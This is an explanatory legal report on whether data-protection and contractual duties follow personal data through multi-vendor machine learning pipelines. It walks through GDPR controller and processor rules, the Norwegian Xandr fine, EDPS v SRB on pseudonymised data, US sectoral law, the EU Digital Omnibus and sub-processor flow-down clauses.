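# Do duties attached to data survive multi-vendor machine learning pipelines?

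## What duties come with data, and who handles it after collection?

A multi-vendor machine learning pipeline is a series of organisations that pass data along and change it on the way. One company collects the data, others add to it, score it or package it for training, a developer trains a model on it, and yet another company puts the model to use. The collector usually has duties attached to the data, such as using it only for a stated purpose or deleting it on request. A handoff is a transfer of data, or of something derived from it, from one organisation to another. What happens to the duties at each handoff depends on law, contract drafting and engineering.

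Organisations nearer the original collection are upstream, and those further from it are downstream. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, use the words more broadly. They call an organisation upstream of another if it supplies anything that materially enables the other's AI work, including chips and computing power.

Suppose a budgeting app collects a customer's bank transactions and promises in its privacy notice to use them only for budgeting, not to sell them, to delete them on request and to keep them for two years. The record then goes to a vendor that adds the customer's employer and income, then to a credit-scoring firm, and then into a training set that a model developer buys. The customer dealt with the budgeting app and has probably never heard of the other companies.

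### Personal data, controllers and processors

Much of the vocabulary comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Its opening chapter, *General provisions*, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person can be identifiable indirectly, through a location, an online identifier or a combination of facts. Deleting the customer's name from the transactions may therefore not be enough, since a salary date, a rent payment and a regular pharmacy could still point to one person. According to the European Commission's *Application of the GDPR*, data that a company has encrypted, or pseudonymised by replacing names with codes, remains personal data if someone can use it to re-identify the person.

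In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending that definition so that data would not necessarily count as personal even if it could be used to identify someone. The member states want to keep the existing wording, as White reported in October 2026 in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations between the EU institutions can begin once the European Parliament has settled its position. A narrower definition would remove some of the records in a pipeline from the GDPR's scope.

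A controller is the organisation that decides, alone or with others, why and how to use personal data. A processor is a company that handles personal data on a controller's behalf. The label depends on what a company does with particular data, so the same company can be a processor for one task and a controller for another. If the vendor in the example appends income figures because the app told it to, and does nothing else with them, it is a processor. If it decides to reuse the records for its own product, it is a controller for that reuse under Article 28 of the GDPR.

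### The duties

Purpose limitation, the duty to stick to a stated purpose, causes the most trouble in machine learning. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. The company must also tell people the purpose when it obtains their data, and the European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* includes this requirement in the rule itself. The United Kingdom kept the regulation after leaving the EU and has since amended its version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, so that the rule expressly covers data collected "from the data subject or otherwise", which means that a company that gets its data from another company also needs a purpose.

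Incompatible is a weaker word than different. A company that wants to use data for a new purpose, and has neither the person's consent nor a specific law behind it, must weigh a list of considerations in Article 6(4):

- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the company;
- the nature of the data, with health, ethnicity, criminal convictions and the like counting for more;
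- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

Using last year's transactions to suggest next year's budget would easily count as a compatible use. Using them for credit scoring looks much harder to defend, because credit scoring has little connection to budgeting and may lead to a refused loan. The GDPR also treats archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics as compatible by default, provided that the company adopts safeguards. The scope of "statistical purposes" matters a good deal to anyone who trains models.

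The GDPR contains no general ban on selling personal data or passing it to another company. Disclosure counts as processing, so it needs a legal basis and has to fit the purpose for which the data was collected. The company must also tell people who the recipients are, or at least what categories they fall into. The app's flat promise not to sell data goes further than the GDPR requires.

The app in the example also promised to delete data on request without conditions, which is simpler and more generous than the statute. Article 17 gives people a right to erasure on six grounds, including when the company no longer needs the data for its purpose, when the person has withdrawn the consent on which the processing rested and no other legal ground remains, and when the processing was unlawful. There are exceptions, for instance for legal claims and for data the company must keep by law. The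 company normally has one month to report what it has done about a request, and can take up to two more months for complex cases. Article 19 requires a controller that erases data to tell each recipient it disclosed the data to, unless this proves impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

The GDPR doesn't set a number of years for keeping data. A company may keep data in a form that identifies people only as long as its purposes require, though longer periods are allowed for archiving, research and statistics. It must tell people the period or the criteria for setting it. The app in the example chose its own limit of two years. If the customer paid rent on 1 March 2026, the app has until 1 March 2028 to get rid of the payment record.

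Confidentiality is partly a matter of security. The GDPR requires protection against unauthorised use, loss and damage, and a processor must ensure that staff who handle the data have committed to keeping it confidential. Companies also make confidentiality agreements, often to protect commercial information that isn't about any individual, such as price lists or machine readings. In that case, the duty comes from the contract.

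Works such as text, photographs and databases can come with licences, which set the terms on which a rights holder permits their use. These terms may require users to credit the author, forbid commercial use, or oblige anyone who builds on the work to release the result under the same terms. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) names copyright law and data protection law as the rules that establish which uses of training data are appropriate. Both can apply to the same record. If the enrichment vendor in the example looks up employers in a directory licensed for non-commercial use only, the record acquires a licence condition that neither the app's operator nor the customer knows about.

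So the same duty can have more than one source. The app's purpose restriction comes from both a statute and a promise, its ban on sale from the promise alone, and its security obligations mostly from the statute. The source matters at the first handoff, because a company's promise to its customer does not obviously bind anyone else. For personal data, the GDPR also imposes a general duty of accountability, under which the controller must both comply with the regulation's principles and be able to demonstrate that it does.

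### The pipeline

In *What Is a Data Supply Chain?*, Reyes and Parella distinguish five ways companies acquire data: building it with their own technology, buying it, scraping it from websites, gathering it by surveillance through devices and apps, and generating it with AI. Their surveillance category includes products that people use to track themselves, such as fitness watches, so the budgeting app fits there. Companies later in the pipeline mostly buy their data, though an enrichment vendor may well scrape some too.

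Data changes form as it moves between companies. It starts as rows, each representing one transaction or one customer. Enrichment adds columns, which hold either attributes from other sources or labels that people or software assign. A label is the answer that a model should learn to give, such as whether a borrower repaid. A scoring firm computes features, which are numbers derived from the raw rows (such as the share of income spent on rent), and feeds them to a scoring model, which returns a single number for each person. A developer then trains a new model on many such records. Training adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, and the developer keeps these weights after training.

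| Organisation | What it passes on | The customer's record at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Collector (the budgeting app) | Rows | Dated payments under the customer's name |
| Enrichment vendor | Rows with added attributes or labels | The same payments, plus employer and income |
| Scoring vendor (the credit-scoring firm) | Features and scores | Share of income spent on rent; a credit score |
| Training-set supplier | A packaged dataset | One entry among many thousands, probably with a code in place of the name |
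| Model developer | Weights, or paid access to the model | No row at all; whatever influence the record had on the weights |
| Deployer (say, a lender) | Decisions about its own applicants | The same influence, now affecting other people |

Once a model has been trained on the customer's record, no one can find and delete that record in the weights as they could in a table. Whether the duties attached to the record also end at that point depends on what the model retains of its training data, which is partly a technical question.

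Real arrangements are more complicated than the table shows. Cen and colleagues describe the AI supply chain as a network because links can run in a loop, as when a deployer's user data goes back to improve the upstream model, and because one organisation often plays several roles. A credit-scoring firm, for example, might assemble and sell the training set itself. Data can also reach a deployed system without passing through training. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) discusses systems that look up internal and external data sources while they run and use what they find to improve the answer. These sources can change from day to day, whereas a developer may fine-tune a model (train it further on specialised data) only once.

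Companies in these networks often know little about the companies they don't deal with directly. Reyes and Parella note that a buyer may think it deals with one supplier when that supplier draws on several upstream sources, each with its own legal and contractual risks. They add that a company with two vendors can discover that both depend on the same source. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a developer that builds a model, a deployer that integrates it into a service and further operators that add processing, all before the system reaches the business that will answer to a regulator for using it. Each tends to keep what it knows about the risks to itself, probably for commercial confidentiality. A promise made to a budgeting customer can easily fail to reach later companies in the same way.

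### What can carry a duty across a handoff

*Decision Provenance* (2018), a paper on tracing data flows between connected systems, lists statutes, contracts and liability as reasons an organisation may have to account for what happened to data. A duty that has to travel with the data could take the form of a law, a contract or a policy tag.

A law can bind whoever holds the data, whatever the holder agreed to. Brown gives the example of a UK business that buys a database of marketing contacts from a UK or EU supplier. Both must comply with data protection law, even if the buyer signed nothing about privacy and never read the seller's privacy notice. Such a law covers only what it defines as personal data, and only the companies and countries it reaches. It also imposes only the duties that the legislature wrote, so the app's promise never to sell may lapse where the GDPR's own rules continue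 to apply.

A contract binds the companies that sign it and can include anything they agree on, such as a ban on resale or a two-year limit. The GDPR requires one between a controller and its processor. It must set out the purpose and duration of the work, restrict the processor to documented instructions, require confidentiality and have the processor delete or return the data at the end, as the controller chooses. But contracts link only companies that deal directly with each other. In Schnurr's example, a company builds a high-risk AI system on a model it reaches through a cloud provider. It has a contract with the cloud provider but may have none with the company that made the model or with whoever supplied the data for fine-tuning it. A duty binds every company in the pipeline by contract only if each one writes it into its agreement with the next.

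A policy tag is a machine-readable statement of permitted uses attached to the data. On the customer's rent payment it might amount to "purpose: budgeting; resale: no; delete after: 1 March 2028". A program requesting the payment declares its purpose, and the software guarding the database checks that purpose against the tag before granting or refusing access, so nobody has to remember the privacy notice. The GDPR does not require such tags, but it contains similar ideas. It defines "restriction of processing" as marking stored data to limit their future processing, and it lets people use automated means, based on technical specifications, to object to the use of their data online.

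A tag only works where the software reads it. If the app exports its table as a plain text file, the rows can arrive at the vendor without their tags. If the vendor's system does not recognise the app's format, the tags will arrive but have no effect. When the scoring firm divides rent by income, the new column has no tag unless the firm's software copies one from the rent or income column. If those columns have conflicting tags, someone has to decide which one applies.

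## Does the law bind the next company that holds the data?

In the European Union, the law normally binds the next company by giving it duties of its own. A credit-scoring firm that buys the budgeting customer's transactions becomes a controller once it decides what to use them for. It then owes the customer most of the duties it would have if it had collected the data itself. The United States has no general federal statute of this kind. A few American laws restrict what the next holder may do with financial, credit or medical data, but much other data is protected only by the collector's promise.

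### A fresh legal basis at each controller

When the app sells the customer's record, the app discloses it and the scoring firm obtains it. Under the GDPR these are two acts of processing, and each company needs a legal basis for its own. Article 6(1) lists six: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a task in the public interest, and legitimate interest.

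The scoring firm has no contract with the customer and probably no easy way to ask for consent, so it is likely to claim a legitimate interest. To do that, it must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and check that the customer's interests and rights do not outweigh it. If the customer objects under Article 21, the firm must stop using the data unless it has compelling reasons that override the objection or needs the data for a legal claim.

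The principles in Article 5 also apply to the firm, including one that limits the data it may hold to what its purpose requires. But the firm has its own purpose and its own deadline. If it can show that assessing credit risk requires five years of payment history, it may keep its record of the 1 March 2026 rent payment until 2031, three years after the app must delete its copy.

The app has to apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4) first, and a sale for credit scoring would probably fail it. A good reason on the scoring firm's part does not make an unlawful disclosure by the app lawful. If the firm later wants to train a marketing model on the records, it has to run its own test. If it compares marketing only with credit scoring, and not with budgeting, the app's original purpose, a record could end up being used for something far from budgeting through several small steps, each compatible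 with the one before.

Article 14 covers companies that get personal data from somewhere other than the person. The scoring firm must tell the customer who it is, what it is doing with the data and on what legal basis, which categories of data it holds, who will receive the data and where it got them. It must do this within a month, or sooner if it contacts the customer or discloses the data to someone else before then. If it buys the record on 1 April 2026, the notice is due by 1 May, or by 10 April if it sends the record to a lender that day. Without the notice, a customer who has dealt only with the app is unlikely to learn that the scoring firm exists, and so can't object to what it does.

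The exceptions to Article 14 are wide enough to matter in machine learning. A company can skip the notice if the person already has the information, or if sending it would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, particularly for research or statistics. It must then protect people in other ways, for instance by publishing the information. A training-set supplier with millions of coded records and no postal addresses would probably rely on the exception for impossibility or disproportionate effort. If it published the information on its website, customers who have never heard of the supplier would be unlikely to see it.

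None of this applies in the same way to a processor, which handles data under the app company's legal basis and is accountable to that company under their contract.

### The Xandr decision

On 2 October 2026 Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, applied these rules to a company in the middle of a chain. It fined Xandr, an advertising exchange now owned by Microsoft, 92 million Norwegian kroner for its use of data about people who had opened the dating app Grindr. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR through the European Economic Area agreement.

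Grindr sold advertising space by real-time bidding, an automatic auction that lasts a fraction of a second. According to *Norway fines Microsoft's Xandr NOK 92m over Grindr users' sensitive data* (Rijo, 2026), opening the app often sent the user's data through Xandr to potentially thousands of companies, which could bid to show that person an advertisement. Xandr worked on both sides of the auction, offering space on behalf of apps and helping advertisers bid for it.

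Datatilsynet found that Xandr had handled at least the fact that a person was using Grindr, the person's advertising ID (a code that lets advertisers recognise a phone) and an IP address. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, reports in *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026) that Datatilsynet classed this as personal data even though the list includes no name. Datatilsynet also classed it as data about sexual orientation, because Grindr is an app for gay, bi, trans and queer people. Article 9 prohibits companies from processing such data unless an exception applies, and the relevant exception here was explicit consent.

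Xandr had not asked anyone for consent and relied on the consent that Grindr collected, which was invalid. Datatilsynet had fined Grindr NOK 65 million in an earlier case. The EDPB's *Norwegian DPA imposes fine against Grindr LLC* explains that Grindr had not properly informed its users about the sharing, so it could not lawfully share the data. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Grindr loses appeal* (2025) reports that the Court of Appeal upheld the fine, and according to the law firm CMS the case went no further. Because Grindr's consent was invalid, Xandr had no legal basis under Article 6(1) and no exception under Article 9, and Datatilsynet found it in breach of both.

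Users' choices may not have reached the companies that received their data. The Norwegian Consumer Council (2021), which had filed the complaint jointly with the privacy organisation noyb, argued that Grindr had no technical mechanism for telling these companies what a user had chosen or for making them comply. Grindr instead told users how to opt out on their own phones. Datatilsynet had already concluded, in its advance notice to Grindr, that this did not satisfy the principle of accountability.

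Rijo (2026), in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*, reports that Xandr argued it was only following Grindr's instructions and that obtaining consent was Grindr's job. In GDPR terms, that is close to calling itself a processor. Datatilsynet rejected the argument because Xandr made its own decisions about the data and profited from it, and a contract could not relieve it of its legal duties. It held that Xandr was a joint controller, sharing responsibility with Grindr for deciding why and how to use the data. Each joint controller must check for itself that the consent is valid and covers its own processing.

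The decision requires a company that relies on someone else's consent to find out what people agreed to, though it does not require every company in a chain to collect consent again. If the credit-scoring firm in the example relied on a consent screen in the budgeting app, it would have to read that screen, see whether it mentioned credit scoring and the firm itself, and check whether a customer could refuse and still use the app. A warranty from the app's operator that "all necessary consents are in place" would not be enough. The scoring firm might well be a separate controller rather than a joint one, since it buys records afterwards and uses them for its own business. But it would still need its own legal basis, so in practice it would have to make the same checks if it relied on that consent.

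According to Rijo's report on the 54-page decision, Datatilsynet found that Xandr already knew about the investigation when it erased records of how it had handled data from Grindr. The technical evidence came from tests that the security firm mnemonic ran for the Consumer Council in the second half of 2019. An investigator who had to depend on Xandr's own files would have had a weaker case, which makes the decision less reassuring.

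The case was also slow. Rijo (2026), in *Norway took 2,453 days on Xandr, then cut the fine*, counts the days from the complaint of 14 January 2020 to the decision and finds three gaps, totalling 1,702 days, in which the decision records no step. The chronology covers only letters and meetings with Xandr, so the authority may have worked on the file during those gaps. The authority still reduced the fine because of the delay. The conduct it examined had ended on 7 April 2020, and by the time of the decision Xandr had changed owners and closed part of its business.

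Even so, the fine is the highest Datatilsynet has imposed. The regulator counted Xandr's direct financial benefit as a major factor in setting the amount, and it calculated the legal maximum, €20 million, from Xandr's turnover, not Microsoft's. (The decision converts the fine to about €8.5 million, the press release to €8.6 million.) Xandr had three weeks from receiving the decision to appeal to Norway's Privacy Appeals Board, and no news of an appeal had emerged by early December 2026.

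A fine also does not retrieve the data. The Norwegian Consumer Council had asked Datatilsynet to make Grindr delete the data it had illegally collected and ensure that the recipients did the same. The decision against Grindr did not address this request, according to the Council's *Grindr hit with € 6.2 million fine in response to complaint*. Xandr was one of five advertising companies in the original complaints, and it potentially had thousands of bidders downstream.

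### Onward use in American law

US federal law regulates personal data sector by sector, so the next holder's duties depend on the kind of record and sometimes on who the holder is.

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 comes closest to a restriction that follows the data. It covers the personal information that banks, lenders and other financial companies hold about consumers. The limits on reuse and redisclosure are in Regulation P, at 12 CFR 1016.11, and a parallel rule for car dealers is at 16 CFR 313.11. What a recipient may do depends on how it got the information. If a bank gives a company customer records to process payments, the company may use them for that job but not to build a marketing list.

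If the bank instead sells a customer list to an unrelated insurer, after telling its customers and letting them opt out, the insurer may use the list for its own purposes. It may pass the list to another unrelated company only if the bank could lawfully have done so directly. So if a customer's opt-out would stop the bank from selling to a particular marketing firm, it stops the insurer too, even though the customer has no relationship with the insurer. The rule limits where the data goes more than how it is used, because the insurer does not need to justify its own use as a European controller would.

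The Fair Credit Reporting Act binds companies that resell credit reports as well as the bureaus that supply them. A bureau may supply a report only for certain purposes, such as deciding on a loan, an insurance policy or a job application. Training a model is not itself on the list. A company that buys reports to resell must tell the bureau who the end user will be and that user's permitted purpose. It must also have reasonable procedures to ensure that the report is resold only for a permitted purpose. If its customer will pass the report on again, those procedures include requiring the customer to identify each end user, certify each purpose and certify that the report will be used for nothing else. The reseller must make reasonable efforts to verify these statements before reselling the report.

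In effect, each sale produces a written assurance about the next one. This gives investigators a paper trail and makes a buyer who lies easier to pursue. But a certificate describes what a buyer intends to do, and a reseller who has checked the buyer's identity and business may still know little about what happens to the report a year later.

The privacy rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, binds only health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and contractors that handle records for any of them. If a patient asks a hospital to send test results to a fitness app, HIPAA usually doesn't cover the app's copy, because the app's operator works for the patient, not the hospital. When a hospital needs a patient's signed authorisation for a disclosure, the form must warn that the recipient may disclose the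 information again and that the rule may no longer protect it.

De-identification also takes data outside HIPAA, without the patient doing anything. The hospital can remove eighteen kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, most geographic detail and exact treatment dates, provided it does not actually know that the remaining data could identify someone. Or it can have a statistical expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. It can then sell the data to a model developer without asking the patients, and the developer can train on it and resell it. If the developer later works out who some of the patients are, HIPAA still does not apply unless the developer is itself an organisation that HIPAA binds.

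For data outside these sectors, the remaining protection is often the collector's promise. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a budgeting app that promises not to sell data and then sells it. The company that bought the data made no promise to the customer, so the FTC would have to show that the buyer's own conduct was unfair or deceptive, which is harder. State law fills part of the gap. California, for example, forbids a company that has bought personal information from reselling it unless the consumer has had explicit notice and a chance to opt out.

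### How a duty can end on the way

Data can also leave the GDPR's scope when it passes from one company to another, although European law has no list of eighteen identifiers. The main authority is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice of the EU decided on 4 September 2025.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After it took over the resolution of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017, it invited the former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they were owed compensation. It then sent some of the comments to Deloitte, the consultancy that had valued the bank. Chiara (2025) reports in *Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law* that the SRB gave every comment a random 33-digit code. Deloitte received 1,104 filtered and grouped comments with their codes but no identifying data, and only the SRB could link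 a code to a person.

Several people complained that the SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, reasoning that coded data is always personal data as long as someone holds the key. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, annulled his decision because he should have asked whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The case arose under Regulation 2018/1725, the equivalent of the GDPR for EU institutions, but both laws define personal data in essentially the same way and the Court of Justice interprets them alike.

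The Court of Justice rejected the EDPS's view that pseudonymised data is personal "in all cases and for every person", according to its press release, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025). If pseudonymisation prevents a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the duty to tell people about recipients arises when the controller collects the data, and the controller must judge from its own point of view whether the data is personal. The comments were obviously personal data for the SRB, so it had to name Deloitte, even if they were not personal data for Deloitte. The court set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the rest of the case back.

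Chiara draws four conditions from the judgment. The sender must have technical and organisational measures that prevent anyone from attributing the data to a person. The recipient must be unable to undo those measures, must be unable to identify people by other means, and must not make the data available to others who could reasonably identify them. The court accepted that the risk of identification can be insignificant if identification is prohibited by law or impossible in practice. The assessment takes account of cost, time and available technology, so a dataset that is anonymous to its holder one year might not be a few years later.

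Suppose the budgeting app replaces its customers' names with random codes, keeps the key, and sells the transaction records to a training-set supplier. The supplier later sells them to a lender that already has accounts for some of the same people.

| Stage | The budgeting app | The training-set supplier | The lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | Needs a legal basis and a compatible purpose for the sale; must tell customers about the supplier or its category | Owes nothing, since it has no data | Owes nothing, since it has no data |
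| Supplier holds the data and cannot identify anyone | Still a controller for its own copy and the key; must handle objections and deletion requests | No GDPR duties for these records: no legal basis, no notice, no deletion | Owes nothing, since it has no data |
| Supplier sells to the lender, which can match payments to its own accounts | Same duties as before | The GDPR applies to the sale, so the supplier needs a legal basis for it and must inform people where it can | Controller of personal data, with its own legal basis and Article 14 notice |

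In the middle row, the customer has a claim only against the app. If the customer asks for deletion, the app must comply, but the GDPR does not require the supplier to do anything, and the supplier could not find the customer's rows anyway. The law firm Covington writes on its blog Inside Privacy that the ruling helps recipients but changes nothing for the original controller, which must comply in full even if the data is anonymous to the company that receives it.

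The result can be different when the data is richer. Deloitte received a small number of grouped comments on one valuation, under tight access controls. Bank transactions contain salaries, rents and regular shops, each with a date, and a supplier with access to other datasets could probably match many of them to people. The supplier would have to show that it could not do so by any reasonably likely means, and consider whether each of its customers could. A supplier that sells to many buyers will find Chiara's last condition especially hard to meet.

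In the Xandr case an advertising ID was also just a code, but that didn't help the company, because Datatilsynet found that the ID, the IP address and the use of Grindr were together personal data. So the ruling in *EDPS v SRB* does not release every company that receives codes in place of names. It does create a reason to dispute the point in each case, and the customer, who doesn't know the transfer took place, can't easily take part in the dispute.

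### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other laws. The Commission said it would save businesses €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Besides the change to the definition of personal data, the Commission wanted an article stating that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI.

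The Council of the EU, in which the member states negotiate, went back and forth on both ideas. Its first compromise text dropped the new definition. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A second text, dated 15 April 2026, explicitly opposed the article on AI, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The language on AI was back in a draft of 21 May, according to Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* (2026).

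Ambassadors agreed the Council's position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a first attempt failed. The text runs to 179 pages, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. It keeps the wording of the definition of personal data, but part of the Commission's idea returns through a new Article 25a, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*. Pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it. If that third party passed the data to someone who can, the transfer would again count as processing personal data. Processors would stay under the GDPR in every case.

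This largely puts *EDPS v SRB* into the statute, and the exclusion of processors usefully clarifies the rule for pipelines. A vendor that labels coded records on the app's behalf could not escape its duties by arguing that it never saw the key, though a company that buys the same records for its own purposes could.

Article 88 bis, on AI, would allow companies to process personal data without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest, to develop and operate an AI system or model. Sensitive data, such as health records, could be in the training data only as a residue that the company did not set out to collect. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

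In *AI* (2026), the organisation noyb objects that the Council's text makes processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, so that the commercial interests of AI companies would generally prevail over people's right to data protection. The provision would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and data that they typed into chats or social networks decades ago. The Council's safeguards consist of references to Articles 21 and 24 of the GDPR, which would apply anyway. Max Schrems, who speaks for noyb, calls the result a "digital expropriation". The organisation expects large American companies to benefit most because they already hold the most data. It also complains that the Commission used a fast-track procedure without assessing the effect on fundamental rights.

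Cornelißen reads the article more mildly. Developers already rely on legitimate interest for training, and the new text would settle the dispute over whether this is legal in their favour. The company would still have to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, because the new article refers to Article 6(1)(f), which requires that weighing. The two accounts differ on whether the weighing would be a real test or a formality. On Cornelißen's description of the text, noyb's "automatically" goes too far, because a regulator could still find that a particular developer's interest did not outweigh the harm.

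noyb's point about safeguards is harder to answer. For a customer at the far end of a data pipeline, the main protection left would be the right to object, and nobody can object to a company they have never heard of. The budgeting customer could refuse consent to the app. The developer that trains on the customer's transactions would not have to ask. Article 88 bis would not, on the other hand, excuse the app from the compatibility test when it sells the data, and so the first handoff might remain unlawful even where the developer had a legal basis of its own.

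The change to the treatment of coded data also worries campaigners. noyb's *Privacy win* (2026), on the Xandr fine, warns that technology companies have lobbied to take online tracking IDs out of the GDPR altogether, which would free businesses like Xandr from the rules that Datatilsynet had just enforced. That warning fits the Commission's proposal better than the Council's, because under Article 25a an exchange would have to show that neither it nor any bidder it sent the IDs to could identify the people behind them.

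The main arguments for the change are lower costs and legal certainty. White reports that Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council presidency, said the measures would cut compliance costs and promote competitiveness and innovation. A developer that trains on data from many suppliers also benefits from knowing which legal basis regulators will accept. Some supporters of reform think the Council conceded too much. The Swedish business federation, in Svenskt Näringsliv's *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, calls the Council's retreat from simplification a step in entirely the wrong direction. Truth on the Market complained in June, in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), that the reforms had mostly moved into EDPB guidance and recitals, the explanatory passages that precede a law's binding articles. That complaint is weaker now that the October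 text has binding articles on both pseudonymisation and AI, though the EDPB would still have to explain what adequate pseudonymisation looks like in practice.

The EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, also criticised the Commission's definition, saying it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, so noyb's statement that the text had German support seems to be mistaken. Germany thought the package protected trade secrets too weakly and had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the cookie rules in advance, objections that had little to do with training data.

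The Omnibus's data provisions are not yet law. The European Parliament still has to adopt its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, and members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. The Parliament and the Council must then agree on a final text. In the meantime, a company that buys personal data must follow the existing Article 6, including its balancing test for legitimate interest, and the court's ruling in *EDPS v SRB*.

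## How do flow-down clauses pass duties to vendors, and where do they fail?

A flow-down clause is a contract term that requires a vendor to impose the same duties on its own vendors. It matters most when the next company is a processor. A processor handles data for the controller's purposes and doesn't need its own legal basis, so the contract has to specify what it may do with the data.

Suppose the operator of the budgeting app hires an enrichment vendor to add each customer's employer and income. The vendor pays a labelling firm to sort payments into categories such as rent and groceries. The labelling firm uses an AI service for the easy cases, and the AI service rents its computers from a cloud provider. The customer's record has now gone through four handoffs, but the operator has signed a contract for only the first.

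### What the contract has to contain

Article 28 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires the contract between a controller and a processor to state the purpose and duration of the work, the type of data, and the categories of people concerned. The contract must also impose a list of duties on the processor.

The vendor's central duty is to process the data only on the controller's documented instructions. The app's operator might instruct the enrichment vendor to look up each customer's employer, estimate an income and do nothing else with the records. Purpose limitation applies to the vendor through this duty. The vendor doesn't have to work out whether a new use is compatible with budgeting, because it may not choose new uses. If it believes that an instruction breaks data protection law, it must tell the operator immediately.

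The vendor needs the operator's written authorisation before it brings in a sub-processor. A specific authorisation names one company and one task. A general authorisation lets the vendor choose sub-processors, but the vendor must tell the operator about each addition or replacement and give it a chance to object. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024* (2024), silence in response to a request for specific authorisation counts as a refusal. Under a general authorisation, the vendor can normally go ahead if the operator says nothing.

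The duty to delete or return the data when the service ends extends to any remaining copies, unless EU or national law requires the vendor to keep them. It doesn't cover everything the operator promised its customers. If the contract runs until 2030, the record of the customer's rent payment of 1 March 2026 must be deleted two years before the deletion clause applies. The operator therefore has to instruct the vendor separately to delete it, and the vendor has to pass the instruction on to the labelling firm. In *The AI Vendor Contract Is Becoming More Important Than the Privacy Policy* (2026), the law firm Tucker Ellis advises companies that buy AI services to set a retention period for each category of data, including prompts, outputs and logs, and considers a promise to delete "in due course" too vague.

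The processor must also give the controller the information needed to demonstrate compliance, allow audits by the controller or its chosen auditor, and help the controller handle people's requests and data breaches. Under Article 33, a processor must report a breach to the controller without undue delay, and the controller then normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. Tucker Ellis recommends a fixed limit in the contract, ideally 24 to 48 hours from discovery. But if the cloud provider discovers a breach and each company takes 48 hours to tell the next one up, the app's operator hears about it after eight days.

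### How the terms reach the next vendor

The flow-down rule in Article 28(4) requires a processor that engages another processor to impose "the same data protection obligations" on it by contract. The enrichment vendor must bind the labelling firm, which must bind the AI service, and so on. The wording can change on the way, because the EDPB asks only that the obligations be the same in substance. This is sensible, since a cloud provider with thousands of customers can't copy out each customer's contract, but someone has to judge at every handoff whether two differently worded terms amount to the same thing. A lawyer at the AI service might decide that "delete within 30 days" and "delete at the next scheduled purge" are close enough.

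If a sub-processor fails in its duties, the first processor remains fully liable to the controller. Suppose the labelling firm leaks the customers' records and the app's operator loses €300,000 as a result. The operator has no contract with the labelling firm, but it can claim the money from the enrichment vendor as if the vendor had caused the leak. The vendor can try to recover the money from the labelling firm but bears the loss if the firm can't pay, so it has good reason to choose its subcontractors carefully.

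A cap on liability can weaken that incentive. If the operator's contract limits claims against the vendor to €50,000, the operator will probably pay the other €250,000 itself. Tucker Ellis advises customers to exclude data breaches and regulatory violations from such caps.

### How far along the chain the controller must look

In July 2024 Denmark's data protection authority asked the EDPB how much a controller has to know about the companies behind its processor. The EDPB answered on 7 October 2024 that the controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor "readily available at all times", however low the risk. The processor must supply this information without being asked and keep it up to date. The app's operator would therefore need the cloud provider's details on file, even though the two have never dealt with each other.

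The opinion bases this partly on people's right to know who holds their data. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that people who ask a controller where their data went are generally entitled to the recipients' actual names. A controller that erases a record must also normally tell the recipients. It can't name or notify recipients it doesn't know about, and it would be slow to react to a breach at a sub-processor it had never heard of.

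The controller must also verify that every company in the chain offers "sufficient guarantees" of proper protection. This duty lasts throughout the processing and applies at every level of risk, though sensitive data calls for closer checks. The controller can start with information from its processor, then send questionnaires, read certificates and audit reports, or visit in person. If the information is incomplete or raises questions, the controller must ask for more.

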